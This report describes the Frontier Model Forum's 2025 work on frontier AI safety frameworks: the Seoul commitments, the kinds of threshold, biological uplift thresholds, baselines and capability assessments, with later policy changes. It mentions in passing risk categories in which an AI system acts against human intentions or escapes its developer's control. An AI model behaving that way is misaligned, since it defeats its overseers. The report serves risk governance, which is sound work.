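# The Frontier Model Forum in the first half of 2025

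## The Forum, the Seoul commitments and the Paris summit

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit through which six large American AI developers write common guidance on the most severe risks of their most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Between January and June 2025 the Forum published three issue briefs, three technical reports and a submission to the US government. It also held a side event at an international summit in Paris and announced an agreement among its members to share safety information. Most of this work concerns frontier AI frameworks, policies in which a developer states in advance which severe risks it watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including all six Forum members, had promised to publish such frameworks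 by the Paris summit, which took place early in the half-year.

### Members, money and mandate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards for the safety and security of frontier AI, to advance the science behind them, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. "Frontier AI" here means the general-purpose models that are state of the art at a given time. The Forum concentrates on threats to public safety and security, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its 2025 workstreams covered biology, cyber capabilities, the security of the models themselves, and frameworks, but not bias, copyright or employment.

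To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, it also needs safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and it must commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Programs accounted for 55% to 61% of spending, and administration for most of the rest. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant program that the four founders and several philanthropies set up in late 2023, is separate from this budget. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over when the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

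Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum, overseen by a board of representatives from the member companies. Four of the six board members have job titles in policy or external affairs, so it is fair to ask whether the Forum is a lobby. It has the US tax status 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations, and says it does not lobby. When the Forum began, Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organization to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum with caution but still use its expertise.

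The Forum's conduct since then fits neither description perfectly. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policy measures. But he then made modest requests on behalf of the industry, advising policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asking for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

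In the same testimony Meserole named the same six members as in early 2025. Three of the four founders may nevertheless be moving part of the Forum's work elsewhere. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that those companies plan a new standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to open by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modeled it on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The new authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, which is close to the first of the Forum's own mandates.

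### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are voluntary. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the first summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France.

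The Seoul commitments set out the companies' promises in eight numbered paragraphs. The companies agreed to assess risks across the life of a model, including before deployment (I), and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated (II). They also agreed to explain what safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds (III) and what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). Paragraph IV contains the strictest promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in these methods (V), internal responsibility (VI), public transparency (VII) and outsiders' role in checking the companies' work (VIII).

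The commitments leave the signatories considerable discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It may also change its approach, provided it explains the change publicly. The one firm requirement about form is that someone should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The text contains no penalties and appoints nobody to judge compliance.

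### The parts of a framework

Six months after the Seoul summit, the Forum turned the commitments made there into an outline that a company could follow. Its issue brief of 8 November 2024, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, divides a framework into five parts and matches each to the commitments.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Seoul paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | The severe threats it watches for, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and how it studies the ways a model could lead to them | I |
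| Capability and risk thresholds | The lines at which a model needs stronger safeguards and at which the risk, without them, is unacceptable, with the reasons for each | II |
| Capability and risk assessments | How, when and how often it tests whether a model has reached a line | I, II |
| Risk mitigation | The safeguards for each line, and a commitment to hold back while they are missing | III, IV, V |
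| Risk governance | Who ensures compliance inside the company, who oversees it from outside, and how the framework can change | VI, VII, VIII |

The parts work in sequence. Suppose a developer worries that a model could help someone without training to make a biological weapon. The developer describes how that might happen and identifies a capability the model would need, which becomes the threshold. It then tests for that capability before deployment and perhaps during training. The Forum mentions one schedule that ties new tests to growth in capabilities, for example with a new round each time they double. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it named beforehand, such as protections against theft and misuse of the model. If those safeguards do not exist yet, the developer restricts further development and public deployment until they do.

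The Forum acknowledged that this scheme uses capability as a proxy for risk. Testers can establish roughly what a model can do, but it is much harder to estimate the probability that someone will use it to cause a disaster.

The brief's wording is firmer on thresholds than on governance. Developers "should" define clear thresholds and describe how they will assess them. On governance, they "may" list their internal compliance commitments, and they specify oversight "as appropriate". The Forum wrote that every existing framework included a commitment to hold back, at a time when only a handful of companies had published a framework.

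### What the Forum issued from January to June 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page has no entry for January 2025. The items for the following months are these, with the Paris event added:

- 7 February: issue brief on the kinds of threshold a framework can use
- 11 February: side event at the Paris summit
- 14 March: submission to the White House on its planned AI Action Plan
- 18 March: issue brief on who should receive which results of biological safety tests
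- 28 March: announcement of the members' information-sharing agreement
- 22 April: post introducing a series of technical reports on frameworks, together with the first of them, on testing for dangerous capabilities
- 12 May: issue brief on thresholds for biological risk
- 13 June: news item on grants for research into AI and biology
- 18 June: technical report on classifying risks and setting thresholds
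- 30 June: technical report on mitigations, the safeguards that lower the risk from a capable model

### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. A month earlier, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues had argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a post on the research institute GovAI's blog, that the summits would be credible only if participants kept the promises made at earlier ones. They wanted the series to become the definitive place for tracking the frameworks, with companies reporting their progress to attendees and more companies signing, particularly from China. They also saw a difficulty in France's decision to widen the agenda to five tracks, including one on the future of work and one on innovation and culture, which left safety as one subject within the track on trust.

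In the Paris summit's closing statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, governments praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not review which companies had kept them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additional signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

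The Forum contributed a 90-minute discussion at the École normale supérieure on the morning of 11 February. Its premise, according to the official program entry, ENS-PSL's *Securing the Future of AI* (2025), was that people who work on AI standards had turned to safety and security, but there was "little consensus" on how frameworks should be structured and implemented. A moderator from the Forum was to lead each of two panels, one on the current science and best practice of writing frameworks and the other on how the standards community could begin to align on their key elements.

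In its annual report, the Forum thanks ten panelists without giving their employers: Joslyn Barnhart, Amanda Craig Deckard, Jonas Kgomo, Chris Painter, Yonadav Shavit, Esther Tetruashvily, Chloe Touzet, Christian Troncoso, Shane Witnov and Ashley Zlatinov. The panelists discussed the core components of a framework and open questions about design and implementation. The report contains no conclusions from either panel. Neither the report nor the Forum's list of publications includes a statement on the outcome of the summit.

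The premise of the event is slightly at odds with the brief of November 2024, in which the Forum described an "emerging consensus" about the purpose and core components of frameworks. The two can be reconciled, because companies may agree on which sections a framework needs and still disagree about what those sections should contain. The Forum took roughly this position in April, when it wrote of a growing consensus on high-level structure and "significant variation" in how developers put it into practice.

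### What the Forum asked of the White House

A new US administration took office in January 2025, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on an AI Action Plan. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) replied on 14 March with three groups of requests.

The first group concerned measurement. The Forum wrote that nobody yet knew how best to test the advanced capabilities of frontier models. It asked the government to keep investing in rigorous, repeatable methods, which it thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy's national laboratories were well placed to refine. It also asked the United States to lead in setting international standards and to work more closely with foreign government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Finally, it asked for national security testing. The government holds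 intelligence about CBRN threats that no company has, so a developer testing its own model for such risks has incomplete information. The Forum wanted programs in which government experts would evaluate voluntarily submitted models before and after release, and it wanted testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories.

All of this would give the developers help or expertise without placing any obligation on them. The submission also does not mention the Seoul commitments or the frameworks, although the deadline had passed only a month before and all six members had published one. The members had plainly not lost interest in the subject, since the Forum began a series of reports on it five weeks later. The omission is plausibly explained by the audience. Dennis and colleagues had observed in January that the incoming administration's rhetoric was moving toward national security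 and away from safety. The Forum described its purpose in the submission as the "secure" development of frontier AI, but used the word "safe" on its membership page in mid-2025.

### How many companies kept the promise

On 22 April the Frontier Model Forum reported that 12 major developers had published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It took this as a sign of growing industry consensus. The count is correct. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had listed the same 12 companies in March. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies in 2023.

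The Forum's post gives this count right after a sentence about the 16 companies that signed in May 2024, so a reader will naturally understand that 12 of those 16 had delivered. But the 12 include Magic and Nvidia, which joined later, as did 01.AI and MiniMax. The proper figures are therefore 10 of the original 16, or 12 of all 20.

The Forum did not name the companies that had published nothing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarized its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same twelve companies as having published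 policies.

Counting documents is also the most generous measure available. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories on 19 February and concluded that ten had not fully met the commitment. Six of those received an F. The best grade, for Anthropic, was B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks the result down into six companies that met the commitments, four that met them partly and six that fell short. This is consistent with METR's index, since ten of the original signatories had published something. The two methods differ on Meta, which has a framework in METR's index but which the Midas Project listed among the ten that had not fully met the commitment. The grades reflect one group's judgment of quality and deserve less weight than the fact of publication.

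METR compared the twelve policies element by element. In March 2025, it found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven. The Forum had found a commitment to hold back in every framework the previous November, but this was no longer universal once more companies had written frameworks. Policies from Forum members also had gaps, as METR found no conditions for halting development in Amazon's and no timetable for evaluations in Meta's. In its December edition, METR counted Meta's policy among those with a timetable but still found no conditions for halting development in Amazon's.

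### The objection to self-written frameworks

The main criticism is that each company writes its own framework, runs the tests, sets the thresholds, decides whether its model has crossed them, and can change them afterwards. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and warned that firms could benefit from the reputation a safety promise brings without keeping the promise.

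Some developers made their commitments conditional. Meta promised certain security measures only so far as they were technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind stated that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. There is a serious argument for this second condition, since one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, but it also allows every company to wait for the others.

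The Forum did not reply to its critics by name. Its closest response was the argument for harmonization in its 22 April post. The Forum argued that if developers implement frameworks in similar ways, everyone knows what counts as adequate practice, outsiders can compare companies' assurances, and broad principles become practices that people can evaluate and improve. It promised technical reports on the separate parts of a framework, including one on third-party assessments, which appeared in August 2025.

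Common definitions are a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, because they would make it much easier to see that one company's threshold is looser than another's. They do not answer the complaint about enforcement, because companies that agree on a common practice can also agree to relax it, or can each depart from it alone. Companies already revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* index shows Anthropic's framework at version 3.4 in late 2026, with two of the revisions falling in the first half of 2025. The Seoul commitments allow for revision, and it is not a fault in itself, but it matters whether a revision makes a framework stricter or looser.

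Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July 2026 review in which seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all members of the Forum, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The grades are open to argument, because the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The finding on pauses is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework.

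Legislators have meanwhile begun to provide enforcement. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in its December 2025 edition, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework".

The Forum had also come to prefer that name. It used "frontier AI safety frameworks" in its brief of 7 February 2025 and in the series it introduced on 22 April, but the title of its 18 June report used "frontier AI frameworks". In its annual report, the Forum also applied the new name to older briefs, though it kept their original titles on its publications page. The workstream on its website was called "Safety Frameworks" in 2025 and "Frontier Frameworks" in 2026. The Forum gave no reason for the change in any of these places. It kept "safety" in its mission statement, and the parts of a framework stayed the same.

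## Thresholds: where developers draw the line

The Seoul commitments let each company choose what kind of threshold to use, and the Forum addressed that choice in three documents. Its brief of 7 February 2025 compares the kinds of threshold. In its brief of 12 May, the Forum looks for a shared threshold in biology, and its technical report of 18 June covers how thresholds work within a framework.

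### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) starts with thresholds based on compute, the computing power used to train a model. Compute is easy for developers to measure, and so far models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss a small, dangerous model and flag many large, harmless ones for testing. The Forum recommended using compute only as a first filter.

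A risk threshold limits the estimated harm itself, expressed as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical limit might be a one-in-a-million chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. Risk thresholds are the closest to what society cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI.

A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model unacceptably dangerous without safeguards. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Developers can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk. But the danger also depends on how the model is deployed, since the same capability matters more in a product open to everyone than in one limited to a few vetted laboratories.

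A developer using an outcome-based threshold lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios that would lead to them, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one. Meta had published a framework of this kind on 3 February, four days before the brief. The scenarios can stay the same while models change, but realistic and complete ones are hard to write. Because of the word "uniquely", the result also depends on what other tools can do, a difficulty the Forum addressed in June.

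### Why the Forum called capability thresholds a compromise

The Forum argued that capability thresholds offer "an effective compromise" between compute and risk thresholds, because capabilities are more closely linked to risk than compute is and are easier to measure than risk. It added that capability thresholds were already the most common kind. It also considered outcome-based thresholds a promising compromise, but said less about them.

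The ranking is right, but a middle position on two scales does not by itself justify choosing capability thresholds. A better reason is that they limit a developer to questions it has some chance of answering. To estimate risk, a developer would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, how many would then succeed, and how much harm they would do. It can test how much its model helps, but it knows little about the rest.

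A developer still has to estimate risk when it sets a capability threshold. To decide which capabilities are too dangerous, it needs at least a rough view of who would use them and with what result. It makes that estimate when it writes the threshold, but the finished wording may show little of it.

The Forum used aviation to explain why it did not recommend risk thresholds for now. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, based on long records and well-understood types of failure. AI developers have no such records, and their models may fail in ways nobody has seen before. On the day the brief appeared, Meserole discussed other industries' thresholds on a panel with a nuclear safety official and an aerospace engineer, according to the program of the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), a side event of the Paris summit.

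The comparison mostly holds, although the lack of past disasters is not the main difference. For large airliners the usual target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer flies a new design that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. Developers have no equivalent rates for the steps between a chatbot's answer and a mass-casualty attack. As the Forum pointed out in June, aviation safety rules also mainly concern accidents, whereas AI frameworks concentrate on deliberate misuse. Attackers look for the weakest point, so past failure rates would be a poor guide even if developers had them.

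Still, this is an argument against relying on a precise number. A company could state what probability of disaster it would accept without claiming to measure that probability well. The Forum did not rule out risk thresholds once better methods exist. It wrote that setting them would involve difficult value judgments and should follow a discussion with people from across the AI life cycle.

### A common line on biology

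Three months later, the Forum applied this reasoning to biosafety. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that the members' frameworks contain slight variations on one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum called this "non-expert uplift", where uplift means how much better people do with the model than without it.

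The table breaks down the members' wordings as the Forum reproduced them in May 2025. Some comparisons in the last column come from the Forum's 18 June report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

| Member and level | Who gets the help | How much help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
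| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability | Cause a mass-casualty event | No baseline in the quoted wording |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed, or to perform consistently | Carry out complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
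| Microsoft, High | A medium-skilled actor, such as someone with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |

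All six companies worry that a model could stand in for expertise that an attacker lacks. This agreement is real and valuable, since a company could have chosen to watch only for help to experts or states. The details differ more than the phrase "slight variations" suggests.

The thresholds differ in who the model helps and with what tasks. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background and so resembles Microsoft's medium-skilled actor more than its low-skilled one. Google DeepMind's wording refers to resources rather than skill, and a trained biologist may have very little money. Anthropic's "or" means that help with obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon could be enough, whereas Amazon's threshold requires that the person be able to produce and deploy one. A model that helped greatly with a single stage might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

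The thresholds are vaguest about how much help a model must give. The Forum wrote that they all qualify uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which is not quite true of the Meta wording it printed. It acknowledged that these words leave the decision to each developer's judgment and make companies hard to compare, and it suggested that the industry agree on a definition. The report of 18 June, the latest paper on thresholds listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, does not supply one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. With wording this vague, two companies could in good faith reach opposite conclusions from the same test result.

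The members differed above this common line. Anthropic had a second threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. Microsoft's and OpenAI's Critical levels covered models that could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI's also covered models that could complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people.

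Information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. The Forum therefore wanted crossing the common threshold to lead only to further assessment or stronger safeguards. It advised developers to base the decision on several kinds of test together.

### Which risks belong in a framework

By June the Forum was asking why frameworks should cover biological weapons at all and leave out most other harms of AI. It gave four features that make a risk suitable:

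- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model adds danger and is not merely as useful as a search engine or another existing tool.
- **Severity and scale:** many people could suffer severe harm, or economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** there is a plausible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the harm could come too fast for a response, or be impossible to undo.

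On severity, the Forum referred to the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. It gave no minimum probability for a risk to count as credible, and warned developers not to ignore likely advances or speculate too much.

Three areas of emerging consensus came out of this: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behavior, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three. Autonomous behavior is the hardest to fit to the criteria because it has no precedents and, according to the Forum, no established assessment methods.

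### Two thresholds in sequence

The February brief treats a threshold as a single line, while the Forum's June report describes two thresholds that a developer applies in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is a capability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Most of the biology thresholds above are of this kind. The second, an acceptable training or deployment threshold, determines whether the developer may release the model, or train it further, once the safeguards are in place.

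This creates an "if-then" structure. If the model stays below the first threshold, the developer keeps its ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches that threshold, the developer adds stronger safeguards and assesses the remaining danger. If that danger is acceptable, the developer may proceed; otherwise it restricts deployment or further training. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed this pattern. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold after the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need still stronger ones.

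Thresholds let a developer decide in advance what to do when a capability appears, without yet building expensive protections that may not be needed for years. The Forum considered this especially useful for risks that have not materialized.

The second threshold, though, is much less precise than the first. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. According to the Forum, the judgment combines the model's capabilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand an attack. The Forum also calls this line a "residual risk threshold". In February the Forum had preferred capability thresholds because risk is so hard to estimate, but in June its approach still relied on a non-numerical estimate of risk when a company decides whether to release a model.

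### Uplift compared with what?

Both thresholds depend on a baseline, the resources a developer measures uplift against. The Forum described a static baseline, which is what existed at a fixed date such as 2023, and a marginal one, which is what people can use today.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices complete a dangerous task 10% of the time with the resources of a fixed past year, 25% of the time with today's tools, and 30% of the time with a new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points over the past year's resources (30 − 10) but 5 points over today's tools (30 − 25). If the company regards 15 points as significant, the model crosses the threshold on the first measure but not on the second.

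The marginal measure allows what the Forum called "risk creep". Suppose four successive models each raise novices' success rate by 5 points, taking it from 10% to 30%. Each developer compares its model with the tools already available, finds an uplift of 5 points and releases it. No model crosses the 15-point threshold, but together they triple the success rate. One careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model, which makes the next one look harmless by comparison.

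A static baseline accounts for the growth, so the third model would reach the 15-point line and the fourth would pass it. The Forum objected that this could handicap a careful developer. If the maker of the fourth model withholds it, novices still succeed 25% of the time with tools already on the market, so the company gives up a product to prevent a further rise of at most 5 points. The Forum doubted that developers could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. It added that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

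This objection is strong if no one can reduce the existing 25%, for example because the weights of a capable model are already on thousands of computers. It is weaker if the 25% comes from services whose owners could still tighten their safeguards. Together, those owners might bring the rate back toward 10%, but each has little reason to start if it looks only at its own 5 points. Both figures are therefore useful, because 5 points is the effect of one more release and 20 points indicates how far the overall danger has grown.

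By mid-2025, the members had mixed the two approaches. Anthropic measured capabilities against the resources of 2023 and OpenAI against those of 2021, but both could reconsider their safeguards if another developer went ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic promised to stay more conservative than the other developer and to call for regulation. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with current tools from the start. Google reserved the right to adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

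The Forum did not choose between the baselines. It mentioned one possible approach, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop a company from falling behind its peers, but it would not stop them all from loosening their standards together.

### What had changed by late 2026

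Anthropic has since changed its policy the most, for the reason the Forum gave. Its earlier policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It replaced them with a third version on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

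Anthropic also addressed the baseline problem. It may argue that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, but if industry-wide risk is high, it must then publish how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk overall, regardless of how much it adds to the risk from other models. These measures are a sensible remedy for concealed risk creep, but they do nothing to stop risk creep that happens openly.

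Anthropic's biological thresholds have changed as well. The lower one now covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, or the online resources of 2023. The upper one, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, concerns new weapons and whether a model can replace the few specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines the baseline for the upper threshold as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

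OpenAI has changed its structure less. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices match new laws, but kept its Preparedness Framework, with its High and Critical levels, as the foundation. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

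Developers have also begun to treat models as having crossed the common biology threshold. Anthropic was the first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, ten days after the Forum's brief. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Both companies applied the threshold once they could no longer show that a model was below it. This is stricter than the threshold's wording requires, and it makes the missing definition of "significant" somewhat less damaging.

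By 2026 the doubt had shifted to the higher threshold. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. It called the second judgment much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about the second. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that second conclusion and pointed out that it depends on evaluations that require a great deal of human work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model. The company released it to the public on 9 November with biological safeguards, and offers it without them only to organizations that apply.

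### How the law defines severe risk

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The $1 billion threshold is far below the tens of billions of dollars in the Forum's June report. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for still larger harms, such as existential threats, and the company covers the statutory definition in separate documents.

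The California law also addresses the baseline. It excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes its concept of "systemic risk" from the Act. The Act refers to significant effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Code specifies no number of deaths or amount of damage, but it names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three correspond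 closely to the Forum's domains. For CBRN, the Code refers to "significantly" lowering the barriers for malicious actors, but it doesn't define that word either.

Both systems use compute as a first filter, the way the Forum recommended. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Both leave capability thresholds to developers. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, and the Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities and to justify them.

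## Testing for dangerous capabilities and acting on the result

To apply a capability threshold, a developer has to find out whether its model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the technical report of 22 April, describes how developers do this. A frontier capability assessment is a set of tests together with an analysis that connects the results to a threat. The developer first works out with specialists how a disaster could happen, since that determines what is worth measuring. The Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment:

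| Assessment | What the developer measures | Reassuring result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Scores on standard tests, compared with an earlier model's | The model is weaker than one judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one whose safeguards it will share | Days |
| Bottleneck | A specific ability that experts believe attackers lack | The model cannot supply that ability | A few days to a couple of weeks |
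| Threat simulation | How far people with the model, or the model alone, get through a large part of an attack, using safe substitutes | The model makes little or no difference | No figure given, but too costly for every model |

### One model, from first screen to trial

Suppose a company is training a new flagship model. It first checks how much computing power the training uses. According to the Forum, some developers exempt models below a certain amount from the assessments, unless a model is specialized in something like biological sequences. The flagship is well above that amount. During training, the company watches early indicators such as benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If these improve much faster than in earlier generations, the company investigates at once and may tighten security, because some capabilities are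 dangerous as soon as someone can steal the model.

Next, in the relative assessment, the company compares the new model with its previous one, which it judged safe without special safeguards. Suppose the previous model scored 60% on a biology benchmark (the numbers here are invented). If the new model scores 55%, and does no better on the other benchmarks, the company can stop testing. If it scores 75%, that might still be acceptable when both models are far from the threshold, but near the threshold a small gain on a benchmark can accompany a large gain in dangerous ability. The Forum thought developers might reasonably test too many models, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. A model with lower scores may also need thorough testing if it has a new kind of ability that could help with laboratory work.

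The company therefore runs a bottleneck assessment. Its experts believe that novices fail at dangerous biology because they cannot work out why an experiment went wrong, so the testers give the model troubleshooting questions and compare its answers with those of virologists. The flagship model does as well as the virologists. The Forum treats performance well below expert level as evidence that the bottleneck remains, which assumes that people with much less than expert ability pose no serious risk.

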